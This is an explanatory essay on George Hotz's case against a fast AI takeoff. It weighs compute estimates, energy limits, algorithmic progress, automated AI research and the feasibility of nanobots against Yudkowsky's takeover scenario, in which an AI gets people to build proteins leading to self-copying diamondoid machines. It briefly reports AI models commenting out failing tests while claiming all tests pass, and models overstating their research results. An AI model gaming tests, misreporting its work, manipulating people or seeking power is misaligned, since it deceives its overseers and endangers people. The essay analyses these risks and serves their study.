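# George Hotz's case against fast AI takeoff and nanotechnology doom

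## What does Hotz deny, what does he accept, and where has he said it?

George Hotz is an American programmer who became known as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone. Sony later sued him for breaking the security of its PlayStation 3. He founded comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device for ordinary cars, and tiny corp, which develops tinygrad, a deliberately small software framework for running neural networks on any hardware. He is a prominent critic of the idea that artificial intelligence could become overwhelmingly powerful very quickly.

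Unlike many critics of AI doom arguments, Hotz expects superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every mental task. He disputes the speed of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff counts as fast, or hard, if it lasts days to months, and slow if it lasts years or decades. Hotz argues that it will be slow, and that no AI, however clever, could skip the slow work of making things in the physical world. He made most of these arguments in 2023, in a podcast, two debates and a blog post.

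### The story he rejects

The idea of a runaway machine intelligence goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1965 paper, Good imagined a machine that could beat any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and the process is now called recursive self-improvement. It has no fixed speed. It can accelerate out of control, or it can die out if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

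Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned for two decades that AI may kill everyone, expected a scenario he calls FOOM. In it, an AI in one place starts to rewrite its own design, goes from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability before anyone can react, and ends up with a lead nobody can overcome. In some versions, the AI gains physical power through diamondoid nanotechnology, hypothetical molecule-sized machines of diamond-like carbon that could copy themselves. Hotz repeatedly brings up these "diamond nanobots."

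The dispute over speed took its present form in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky held that a few deep insights into how minds work could put one project far ahead of the world. Hanson replied that progress mostly comes from many small innovations, spread over many people and firms that copy and trade with one another, so no single project gets far ahead of the rest. He thought a machine economy might double in weeks or months, but he expected the growth to be widely shared. Hotz holds that growth will be both slow and shared, and these two claims need separate evidence.

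### Four statements in one summer

In June 2023, during Hotz's third appearance on his podcast, Lex Fridman asked him whether he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI will almost surely kill everyone. Hotz answered, "Yes, but maybe for a different reason" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for George Hotz*). About three minutes later he took much of that back. "I think AI kills everything we call society today," he said, but he did not think it would kill the human species, which he considered incredibly hard to do.

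Hotz described two routes to disaster to Fridman, and neither involves a runaway machine. In the first, people use AI as a weapon. He argued that nuclear weapons have not killed everyone because they are nearly useless for tactical aims, since a conqueror wants a country to rule and gets irradiated rubble. AI, in his view, is a "little red button" that people will actually press. The second route is wireheading, the pursuit of stimulation until nothing else matters. People stare at an endless video feed and forget to eat, or they simply stop having children. He pictured some people escaping and rebuilding as something like the Amish, with strong taboos against technology. He thought the AIs themselves would probably die out, since machines cannot reproduce without factories.

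In the same conversation, he said that the danger comes from other humans using the machine. But he also told Fridman that an agent that far outclassed a person "will be able to completely manipulate you". This is a bigger concession than it looks, because getting people to do things is one of the oldest ways of gaining power and doesn't require nanotechnology.

Later that summer Hotz debated Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, on the show *Machine Learning Street Talk*. In his opening statement, Hotz argued that machine intelligence grows gradually. He said people changed little between 1980 and 2020, while computers changed greatly between the Apple II and the 2020 MacBook. Because human ability is nearly flat and computer ability is climbing, computers overtake people at some point, and Hotz saw no reason for them to stop improving there. He also saw no moment at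 which a machine suddenly becomes conscious or intelligent.

Hotz said he could live happily in a world full of superintelligences, but he was afraid of a world in which one company or a small group had one and he did not. He compared that world to a chicken farm, where one man rules a great many chickens because he is cleverer than they are, and Hotz would be one of the chickens. He also compared it to a 51 percent attack, the cryptocurrency term for what becomes possible when one party controls most of a network's computing power. His remedy was open-source AI.

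Leahy shared the fear of misuse but doubted that anyone would control a superintelligence well enough to misuse it. He argued that nobody knows how to control one, so by default nobody will have one working for them, and humans will be left out while the machines deal with each other. Hotz accepted that a certain kind of powerful optimiser (a system that pushes hard towards some goal) seeks power, but asked whether it would get any. He said that he sought power himself and people kept getting in his way. The comparison holds only while the AI's lead over everybody else is about as small as Hotz's own, and the size of that lead is in dispute.

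Hotz then debated Yudkowsky for ninety minutes on YouTube on 15 August 2023, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moderating. He began by accepting that recursive self-improvement is possible. He also accepted the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence and its goals are independent, so a brilliant machine need not be kind. But he did not accept that an intelligence could go critical on a server farm, like a reactor, and kill everyone with diamond nanobots. He considered that an extraordinary claim and asked for extraordinary evidence.

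Yudkowsky mostly declined to argue about the speed of takeoff, saying that doom does not require FOOM. Hotz more than once took this as agreement that there would be no FOOM, and Yudkowsky repeatedly replied that he had not agreed to that.

Hotz was less precise about dates than about principle. He said there would be no superintelligence within ten years. He then allowed that machines might pass humans at every task within ten years, including AI design and manipulation, and added that fifty years would not surprise him. At the close he said he had come to argue against a FOOM in under ten years, which could mean one that starts before late 2033 or one that takes less than a decade. If AI improved steadily and reached superintelligence in 2032, his prediction of no superintelligence within ten years would be wrong, but that would not refute his case against a FOOM.

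*Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which Hotz posted the day after the debate on the blog he writes under his old hacker name, geohot, is the nearest thing to a written statement of his case. He introduced his account of the crux of the disagreement as "spitballing". He wrote that the rise of thinking machines will be "slow and predictable", as the rise of "muscle machines" was. To support this, he roughly estimated the world's computing power and remarked that a superintelligence that cannot crack modern encryption should not be expected to design nanobots on the first try either. He said an economy that doubled every day would scare him, but one that doubled every two years "sounds awesome".

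By then, however, Hotz thought the crux was whether advanced AIs will resemble formal systems, about which one can prove things, or "inscrutable weight matrices", the vast tables of numbers inside present neural networks, rather than how fast AI will advance. He expects the matrices, more or less forever, and is glad of it because of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both would prefer that neither did. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences would find a way to cooperate in a single round of it. Hotz was "99% sure" that this is impossible for complex systems in the real world with limited time. If he is right, the machines cannot rely on one another enough to form a bloc against humanity, and power stays divided however clever they get. This is an odd basis for the argument, because groups form without proof that their members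 will cooperate. Hotz had made the same point to Leahy when he described the founding of America as a lot of people agreeing to team up.

### How much the concessions give away

Because Hotz grants that self-improvement is possible, he has to argue about its rate. His case therefore depends on how much computing power exists, how fast factories can add to it, and how hard it is to search for better designs.

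The second concession, that intelligence and goals are independent, weakens his case more than he seems to notice. When Leahy asked what he would do with an AI that might go rogue, Hotz said he would be nice to it, treat it as an equal and hope for the best. He added that an AI whose makers kept it in a box would resent them and kill them. Gratitude and resentment are human reactions with a history in human evolution. If a machine's goals can be anything, there is no particular reason to expect it to have either reaction.

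He also grants that machines will surpass people and that intelligence is dangerous, which he told Leahy was obvious. So his position offers no assurance about the long run. He denies that control could be lost all at once, to a single system, by means that no one saw coming. In the scenario he attacks, the AI improves suddenly, does so on computers alone, then masters molecular manufacturing and kills everyone. Refuting any one of these steps defeats that scenario, but not a slower one or one in which the AI works through people.

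### From takeoff to valuations

In June 2025 Hotz gave an interview to TBPN, a technology talk show. According to the summary in TBPN's *George Hotz* (2025), he dismissed AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a marketing term, arguing that every computer is general-purpose by definition, and he found talk of doom too vague to act on. He warned instead of ten dedicated agents, running at a thousand times real time, all working to manipulate one person into a purchase or a political preference. He had described the same fear to Fridman two years before, but without these numbers.

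Two of his remarks in that interview bear directly on takeoff. He said that investors put in exponentially more capital for linear gains. If that holds, a self-improving AI's progress would slow unless its inputs also kept multiplying, though much depends on how gains are measured, since a steady rise in a test score may mean little or a great deal in practice. He also said that current systems need about a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a task. Hotz meant this as a reason for patience with robots and self-driving cars, but it can also support the case for fast takeoff. The human brain is proof that far more efficient learning is possible, and an AI that discovered how to do it could improve a great deal without new chips.

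Hotz has changed his mind about large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, more than he has about takeoff. The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be one of the most costly* (2026) quotes his earlier praise for OpenAI's o1-preview as "the first model that's capable of programming (at all)". But in *The Eternal Sloptember*, his post of 24 May 2026, he wrote "Agents cannot program." He had spent six months trying agents, models that write and run code on their own, on parts of tinygrad and on reverse-engineering a USB chip. He placed himself in "the LeCun/Marcus camp", after Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two researchers who doubt that LLMs will ever be truly intelligent. Yet he also wrote that the models clearly solve mathematical problems he could not solve in a lifetime, and that deep learning is still the way forward, provided it includes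 world models, which are internal representations of how an environment behaves.

Other programmers reached the opposite conclusion over the same months. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, said in autumn 2025 that agents did not work, but changed his mind after the next round of models. The Decoder reports that he now thinks skilled users gain far more than tenfold from agents, though he says the code is often "really gross".

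Hotz's requirements for AGI have shifted somewhat. In 2023 he told Fridman that text prediction would never yield AGI and that getting there would probably take reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward, "in fancy environments". Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has since become a standard way to train coding models. In May 2026 he dismissed that too, complaining of models that comment out a failing test and then report that every test passes, though he may think the training environments were still too simple.

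In *The Doom Justifies the Valuation*, posted on 21 June, Hotz argued that frightening predictions keep money flowing into the leading AI companies. His post of 12 July softened the verdict he had given in May. According to Galstian (2026) in *Geohot on LLMs*, which dates the July post 21 June, Hotz now thought he had been too harsh, reported "some boost from the models", and believed he was getting better at using them. He still attacked the warning that people who fail to adopt AI at once will sink into a "perpetual underclass", and rejected the leap from useful models to imminent superintelligence.

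Galstian takes Hotz to deny that present progress leads to superintelligence at all. Some other readers read the post as claiming only that superintelligence will not arrive suddenly and shut everyone else out of the wealth it creates. This narrower reading fits the rest of the record better, since even in May, at his most scornful, Hotz was looking forward to "armies of robot associates" that he could trust with his code.

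Hotz's view of takeoff has hardly changed since 2023, but his view of monopoly has. He told Leahy that he feared a single owner of superintelligence. By 2026 he was arguing that AI will create enormous value but that the leading companies will fail to capture it, because open models follow so close behind. If that forecast holds, the single owner he feared will not emerge. Hotz also credits AI's progress more to Moore's law, the long-running growth in what a chip can do, than to any company's discoveries. His case therefore rests mainly on the supply of computing power, as it did the day after the Yudkowsky debate.

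## How fast could AI improve itself, given limits on compute?

A self-improving AI needs chips to run on and to run experiments, and Hotz thinks the world has far too few for a sudden takeoff. His main evidence is a rough estimate of the world's total computing power, or compute.

### Sixteen doublings

In *A Person of Compute*, written in 2023 under the name geohot, Hotz estimated that a human brain performs 20 petaflops, or 2 × 10^16 arithmetic operations per second, and called this amount one person of compute. Matching it took 64 of Nvidia's A100 chips, in a single rack drawing about 30 kilowatts. He called a desktop computer, at a four-hundredth of a person, "something like a mouse". $100 billion, his figure for the cost of the International Space Station, could buy 400,000 people of compute. He called this amount a Tampa, after the city in Florida.

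The day after the Yudkowsky debate, Hotz used the same unit to compare machines with humanity. Eight billion people at 20 petaflops each make 160,000 zettaflops (one zettaflops is 10^21 operations per second). He put all the machines in the world at 2 zettaflops, so humanity's total was 80,000 times larger, a gap of about 16 doublings. Factories were adding about 0.5 zettaflops a year, so he took the doubling time to be four years. At that rate, machines would need about 65 years to catch up.

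Even on his own numbers, doubling would take less than four years. He assumed that production would keep growing in proportion to the total, and a total that grows by a quarter each year doubles in about three years. He had assumed much faster progress in *A Person of Compute*, where chips double in power every two years, and concluded that a single computer costing as much as the space station would match all of humanity in 24 years.

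AI compute has since grown much faster than either post assumed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, data and money going into AI, estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. By January 2026, the total had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Each H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second, according to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. The total is therefore about 15 zettaflops, which leaves a little over 13 doublings.

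| Growth assumption | Starting point | Doubling time | Machines match humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz's estimate | 2 zettaflops, August 2023 | 4 years | about 2088 |
| Hotz's production figures, compounded | 2 zettaflops, August 2023 | 3.1 years | about 2074 |
| Growth in newly added AI capacity, autumn 2026 | 15 zettaflops, January 2026 | 9 months | early 2036 |
| Growth in total AI capacity, January 2026 | 15 zettaflops, January 2026 | 7 months | late 2033 |

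The seven-month figure comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's later estimate of nine months covers only new capacity, but total capacity will grow at the same rate if the trend lasts.

This growth may not last. Additions of compute grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since, and Epoch sees some signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant. Power is a more serious obstacle, and a better argument for Hotz's conclusion than the one he gave. The 15 zettaflops needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 13 kilowatts per person of compute. At that efficiency, eight billion people of compute would draw more than 100 terawatts, about five times humanity's current total energy use. Unless chips become far more efficient, growth will slow long before AI compute matches humanity's.

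But it isn't clear why machines would need to match humanity's total compute. Very few of the world's eight billion people design AI systems. By Hotz's measure, the machines of 2023 already had the compute of 100,000 people, far more than the leading AI laboratories employ. They didn't do the work of 100,000 researchers because nobody had the software for it, and we can't predict from compute alone when somebody will.

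Hotz's own predicted dates also fall before parity. In *A Person of Compute* he called 2038 his "lifelong estimate for what most people consider the Singularity", which is fifty years before machines catch up in his August calculation. According to a 2016 speaker biography for the computing association USENIX, he thought that "we have about 19 years left on this planet", which points to 2035.

Hotz still counts 20 petaflops of compute as one person. When surprisetalk (2026) linked to his January 2026 blog post, *Will I ever own a zettaflop?*, on the programmers' forum Hacker News, readers quoted his hope of having "50,000 people working for you, all aligned with you, all answering as one". That number is a zettaflops divided by 20 petaflops. One reader objected that a million copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would not write a better novel than a hundred copies, or even one, because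 the underlying model sets the limit. Another replied that people would use that much compute for quite different things. The first reader's objection also applies to Hotz's calculation, which treats a large amount of compute as a large amount of thought.

### An economy that doubles every two years

Hotz then moved from compute to the whole economy. World output grows at about 3 percent a year, so it doubles in about 23 years. He reasoned that machines "double 10x faster" and will slowly take over the work, so the economy will eventually double about every two years.

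The factor of ten comes from a different comparison, between the growth of the human population and the growth in the number of machines. The human population has never doubled in less than about 35 years, and Hotz's machines double in four, which is roughly ten times faster. He then applied that ratio to economic growth by analogy, which gave him an economy that doubles every two years. But if machines do all the work and their number doubles every four years, output should also double every four years, unless each machine keeps becoming more productive.

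Doubling every two years is also a strange example of slowness, since it means growing 41 percent a year, and no large economy has sustained anything close to that. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of the argument from Robin Hanson with a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. By this definition, Hotz's economy could be partway through a slow takeoff, with annual doubling still to come. Hotz and Christiano agree that there will be warning, but Christiano's "slow" takeoff could still transform the world within a decade or so.

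### Is the brain already as efficient as physics allows?

Hotz also has an argument from physics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Hotz wrote that the brain "seems to be pretty close" to this limit, because evolution optimises hard for efficiency. He thought current silicon was 10 to 10,000 times away from the limit and would reach it soon. If so, machines can never think using much less energy than humans do.

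At body temperature, the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase 6.7 × 10^21 bits a second at that limit. In the debate, Hotz estimated that the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, half the figure on his blog. At that rate, each operation uses enough energy to erase about 670,000 bits.

How efficient the brain is depends on how many bits each operation has to erase. If an operation has to erase one bit, the brain is nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from the limit, which is the figure Yudkowsky gave. If it has to erase about 70, the gap is four orders. Hotz said the gap was about one order, which would require each operation to erase some 67,000 bits.

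The blogger Jacob Cannell has defended a number in that direction. He argues, as quoted in a reply titled *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, that a synapse, the junction between two neurons, performs an analog multiplication, which needs orders of magnitude more energy than flipping a binary switch. He adds that any computer uses most of its energy to move signals. Yudkowsky answers that the brain moves its signals very wastefully. Sending one signal across a synapse takes thousands of molecules, which the cell must then pump back, and each step uses energy.

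Physicists whom the grant-maker Open Philanthropy consulted were closer to Yudkowsky's view. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentioned biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Jared Kaplan, who later became Anthropic's chief science officer, told Open Philanthropy that the brain almost certainly performs many orders of magnitude less computation than its energy supply would permit. Cannell's claim concerns only conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each signal, and he may be right that engineers will struggle to beat the brain with those. Hotz's claim is about the Landauer limit itself and is very probably wrong.

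Even if Hotz were right, it would not help his case much, because the limit is on computation per unit of energy, and a data centre can use far more than a brain's 20 watts. His point that evolution kept brains small to save food hardly applies to a machine with its own power station. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts the power capacity of OpenAI's computers at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts two years later, as much as 95 million brains use. The record for a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

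His figures also show how much chips could improve. The 2023 rack drew 1,500 times as much power as the brain it was supposed to match. If chips became as efficient as brains, a humanity of compute would need only 160 gigawatts, about sixteen times what the world's AI chips needed at the start of 2026. The brain proves that such efficiency is possible, so machine intelligence could become cheaper.

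Hotz has a practical point about how quickly chips will improve. In Latent Space's *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, a 2023 interview, he dismissed start-ups that promise hundredfold gains from exotic chips, and expected improvement from more ordinary changes such as simpler memory management. He allowed one exception, chips without a central clock, which he said might work in theory. Humans couldn't design them, he said, but perhaps AIs could.

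### A better algorithm on the same chips

Connor Leahy's route to a sudden takeoff needs no new hardware. He told Hotz that he couldn't rule out algorithms orders of magnitude better than anything known, so that human-level intelligence might run on something like a phone. If such an algorithm is not especially hard to find, an AI might find it first. Leahy thought this unlikely, but he pointed out that a human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and built in much the same way, and that this modest difference was enough to take humans from almost no technology to the Moon.

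Hotz agreed that the idea was potentially plausible but doubted it. He argued that software and hardware have improved at similar speeds, citing the history of factoring algorithms, so a sudden gain of a million or a billion times would shock him. He was probably thinking of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which Katja Grace wrote for Yudkowsky's institute. Grace found that in several fields, including factoring, better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Hotz also argued that discoveries take something like ten years to put into production, which he said he had learned from running a company.

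The delay is a weak reply, because a new algorithm can run on existing chips the day somebody writes it. A new material does need factories, and the delay came up just after the two men had mentioned a superconductor made from lead and copper. Software has delays of its own, but AI is already shortening some of them. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an account, apparently from Anthropic, of Claude's first move onto AMD's chips. Bringing a new kind of chip into use had previously taken dozens of engineers several months, but Anthropic's Mythos model did it in three days with almost no human help.

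Later evidence also counts against the claim about equal speeds. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that AI algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so developers need about a sixth as much compute to reach the same ability as a year earlier. At that rate, software would improve a millionfold in under eight years, while Hotz's chips, which double every two years, would take forty. The software gain could come from many discoveries, none of them shocking on its own.

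Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a fuller version of Leahy's argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes doesn't expect language models to reach superintelligence. He thinks the human brain runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out and that needs far less data and compute than current methods. Once an AI using such an algorithm does anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence will take perhaps zero to thirty person-years of further research, which a small team could do in months.

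Hotz told Leahy that present methods might be inefficient by a factor of ten, but not a million. He added that humans might compete with chess programs again if somebody trained a child on nothing but chess, every night, as we train the programs. The brain is some evidence against his factor-of-ten estimate, since Hotz himself said that a person needs about a thousandth of the data. But neither Leahy nor Byrnes can show that anyone is about to find a method that efficient. For now, their argument is a reason not to be certain of a slow takeoff, but it doesn't justify expecting a fast one in any given year.

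### What happens when AI does the research

Whether self-improvement speeds up or dies out depends on how much each round of research yields. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the condition in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose doubling the total research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software r times. Once AIs do the research, each doubling in efficiency also doubles the effort, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling then arrives sooner than the last if r is above one, but takes longer if r is below one, in which case progress fades unless the supply of chips keeps growing. Hotz's remark that investors pay exponentially more for linear gains suggests he expects r to be below one.

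Several recent measurements point towards acceleration. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to complete it half the time. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now manage up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that estimate, so the trend is more informative than the exact share.

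Having new ideas has proved harder to automate than engineering. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results. This supports Hotz's belief that finding better designs is hard, but it is only one test of two models. If the trend held, the abilities that METR measures would have doubled three times in the following year.

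Testing good ideas also takes chips. If a laboratory can make up for scarce compute with more or cleverer researchers, then millions of AI researchers could make rapid progress on the chips that already exist. If it can't, most of them will be waiting to run experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers could replace compute. When they accounted for the growing size of the largest experiments, they found the opposite, that adding more of either did almost nothing without more of the other. There is too little data to settle the question, and Hotz's case against a sudden takeoff depends more on the answer than on his count of zettaflops.

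Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) gives some support to both sides. He wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in model capabilities, whereas Hotz gives most of the credit to Moore's law. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had usually guessed. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory can use relatively little compute to train its finished models and still need enormous amounts for the research that makes them possible.

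### What would worry Hotz

Hotz told Leahy that two signs would frighten him. One was being able to do "a humanity's training run" in 24 hours. If all human brains together run at 160,000 zettaflops, a day of their thinking takes 1.4 × 10^31 operations, over 100,000 times more than it took to train most Claude models of 2026. He also spoke of using as much compute in a day as human civilisation had used in two million years. Taken literally, and assuming roughly 100 billion lives of about thirty years each, that comes to about 10^36 operations.

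By this measure, there is nothing to fear for years. All the world's AI chips, running at full capacity for a day in January 2026, would have performed about 10^27 operations. But an alarm that measures only compute becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, because a dangerous system would need less compute each year, and in Leahy's scenario the alarm would never go off.

His other sign was a system as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, that had learned from simple rules, as MuZero had. MuZero is a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. He wasn't scared of language models, because they learned from human writing and, as he saw it, produced a slightly mixed-up version of the internet. Leahy replied that he would worry about a MuZero-style system that started from GPT-4.

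The industry went on to build roughly this hybrid. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1-Zero in January 2025. Its engineers took a model trained on human text and rewarded it for solving problems with checkable answers, without showing it worked examples of human reasoning. The model's score on a well-known American mathematics competition rose from 16 percent to 71 percent. R1-Zero does not meet Hotz's condition as he stated it, because the model started from human text and people chose the problems. But it undercuts his stated reason for feeling safe, since a model that finds its own way to an answer is no longer just repeating what people wrote.

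Hotz's forecast of no superintelligence within ten years runs until August 2033. In the debate, he defended it by pointing to his 2015 prediction that there would be no self-driving cars for ten years. That prediction is weak support, since Waymo was selling driverless rides in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles within that time. His forecast may still prove right. But if AI compute kept growing as it did in 2025, machines would match humanity on his own measure within months of the deadline, rather than in the late 2080s as he originally calculated.

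## Could a superintelligence design and build nanobots without long experiment?

An AI would still have to act on the physical world however fast it improved itself, and Hotz thinks this is the weakest part of the story of sudden doom. His first reason is that a design that works the first time is hard to find, and his second concerns how machines reproduce.

### From proteins to diamond

Yudkowsky gave his standard version of the story in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, first posted in 2022. An AI designs some proteins and gets unsuspecting people to make and combine them. The proteins form a primitive factory, which builds the diamondoid machines. These copy themselves using air and sunlight, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In *Full Transcript*, a 2023 interview with the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless,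 he said that an AI as smart as he is could do this, and that a smarter one might think of a better way.

The protein half of this plan has much stronger evidence than the diamond half. Proteins are real molecular machines, and laboratories already make them to order. Nobody has built a self-copying machine out of diamond, an idea that comes mostly from the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined assemblers, devices that hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond where the designer wants. He worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992).

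Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought assemblers were physically impossible. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced the two men's letters debating this. Smalley had objected that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to fit around the atoms they had to control, and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler answered that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins), need no fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said that dry machinery could bring the molecules together instead. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

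Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build things, which Smalley never denied. He doubted that they could do so outside water, as Yudkowsky's scenario requires once the proteins start building with diamond. Drexler's account also partly supports Hotz. Drexler's design had no swarms of free-roaming replicators, and he expected that building a nanofactory would take "a multistage systems engineering effort". He was thinking of human engineers, but he didn't suggest that anyone could skip the stages.

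### What happened in the laboratory

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) looked into what became of Drexler's programme and found that Yudkowsky had apparently coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" in 2021. The research behind it was real, though. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a collaboration that aimed to mass-produce molecular structures by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030. Most of its members worked on theory. In one of their simulations, a germanium-tipped tool failed four times out of five to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In a later, more detailed simulation, the same kind of tool succeeded every time.

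Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. After ten months his group had a few blurred images of a diamond surface, and it switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare. titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least sixty years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Several readers objected that the difficulties of a small, underfunded human project are weak evidence about a superintelligence. The objection is fair, but it leaves only the physics to go on, and that is still unsettled.

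The work has since revived. Freitas and Merkle are now researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) reported that the company's team had placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface, at four degrees above absolute zero. The largest pattern had 18 carbon atoms. The team also joined carbon atoms to each other in short chains. The four steps needed for one eight-atom structure succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time, so the whole sequence should work about 70 percent of the time.

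This is progress on a problem that titotal had described as fairly dead, but a self-copying machine would take far more steps. Even if each step worked 99.9 percent of the time, a sequence of ten thousand steps would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts unless the machine could correct its own errors. The team also built on silicon, so working with diamond remains as difficult as Moriarty found it.

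The same experiments show how far theory can replace trial and error. Blue, Morin and colleagues (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026) first worked on bare silicon, where they got the result they wanted only 40 to 60 percent of the time and could plan about five steps ahead. They reasoned from calculated bond strengths that replacing one germanium atom in the tool with carbon would make it better at removing silicon atoms. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

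But calculations can mislead too. To place carbon on silicon, Cowie's team needed one bond to break before another. A simple calculation suggested that this bond was slightly stronger than the other, but in the experiment it nearly always broke first. A fuller simulation of the process agreed with the experiment. A superintelligence would presumably have much better simulations, but it would still need some way to find out which to trust.

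### Is a design like an encryption key?

Hotz compared designing nanobots to breaking the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's internet traffic. "Search and optimization are not magic, they are just hard," he wrote. He thought that since we accept that a superintelligence won't crack AES keys, we should accept other limits of the same kind.

The shortest AES key has 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. If all the AI chips in the world at the start of 2026 could test one key with each operation, they would need about 700 million years to try them all. By the time of the debate, the best attack cryptographers had found on the full cipher was only about four times faster than trying every key.

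But AES is hard to search because cryptographers designed it to be. Only one key is right, and a guess that is wrong in a single bit produces the same sort of gibberish as one that is wrong in sixty. If the cipher revealed how many bits of each guess were correct, an attacker could change one bit at a time and find the key in about 130 guesses. Engineering is usually closer to this easier search. Many different bridges can carry the same traffic, and engineers can tell from where a bridge sags which part to strengthen.

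Yudkowsky makes the related point in *AGI Ruin* that one bit of new information can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so in principle a very good reasoner could learn a great deal from very little evidence. Human scientists come nowhere near this limit. In the debate, Yudkowsky kept asking why the search for a nanobot design should be so hard, and Hotz mostly answered that people can't design nanobots. The same was once true of many things that people later designed.

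The AES key analogy works better for one-shot design, where the designer can't learn from physical prototypes that partly fail. All the partial feedback then has to come from simulation. If the simulation is accurate, the AI can work through many failed designs in software and then build one that works the first time. If it isn't, the AI may end up with a design that works only in the simulation. The argument therefore depends on how accurately a superintelligence could simulate chemistry, which the analogy doesn't address.

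Hotz also believes more generally that "hard things are actually hard", as he told Fridman. He was talking about P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Like most experts, he thinks the answer is no. But he added that factoring large numbers probably has a fast solution, which most experts doubt. Such a solution would break another widely used kind of encryption.

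In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic puzzle about whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together, takes exponential time to solve. P versus NP remains open. The refutation does not by itself break AES, because it concerns how quickly the work grows as puzzles get larger, and an AES key has a fixed length. But it weakens arguments based on what "we accept" about hard searches, since most experts had accepted this hypothesis for decades before an AI refuted it.

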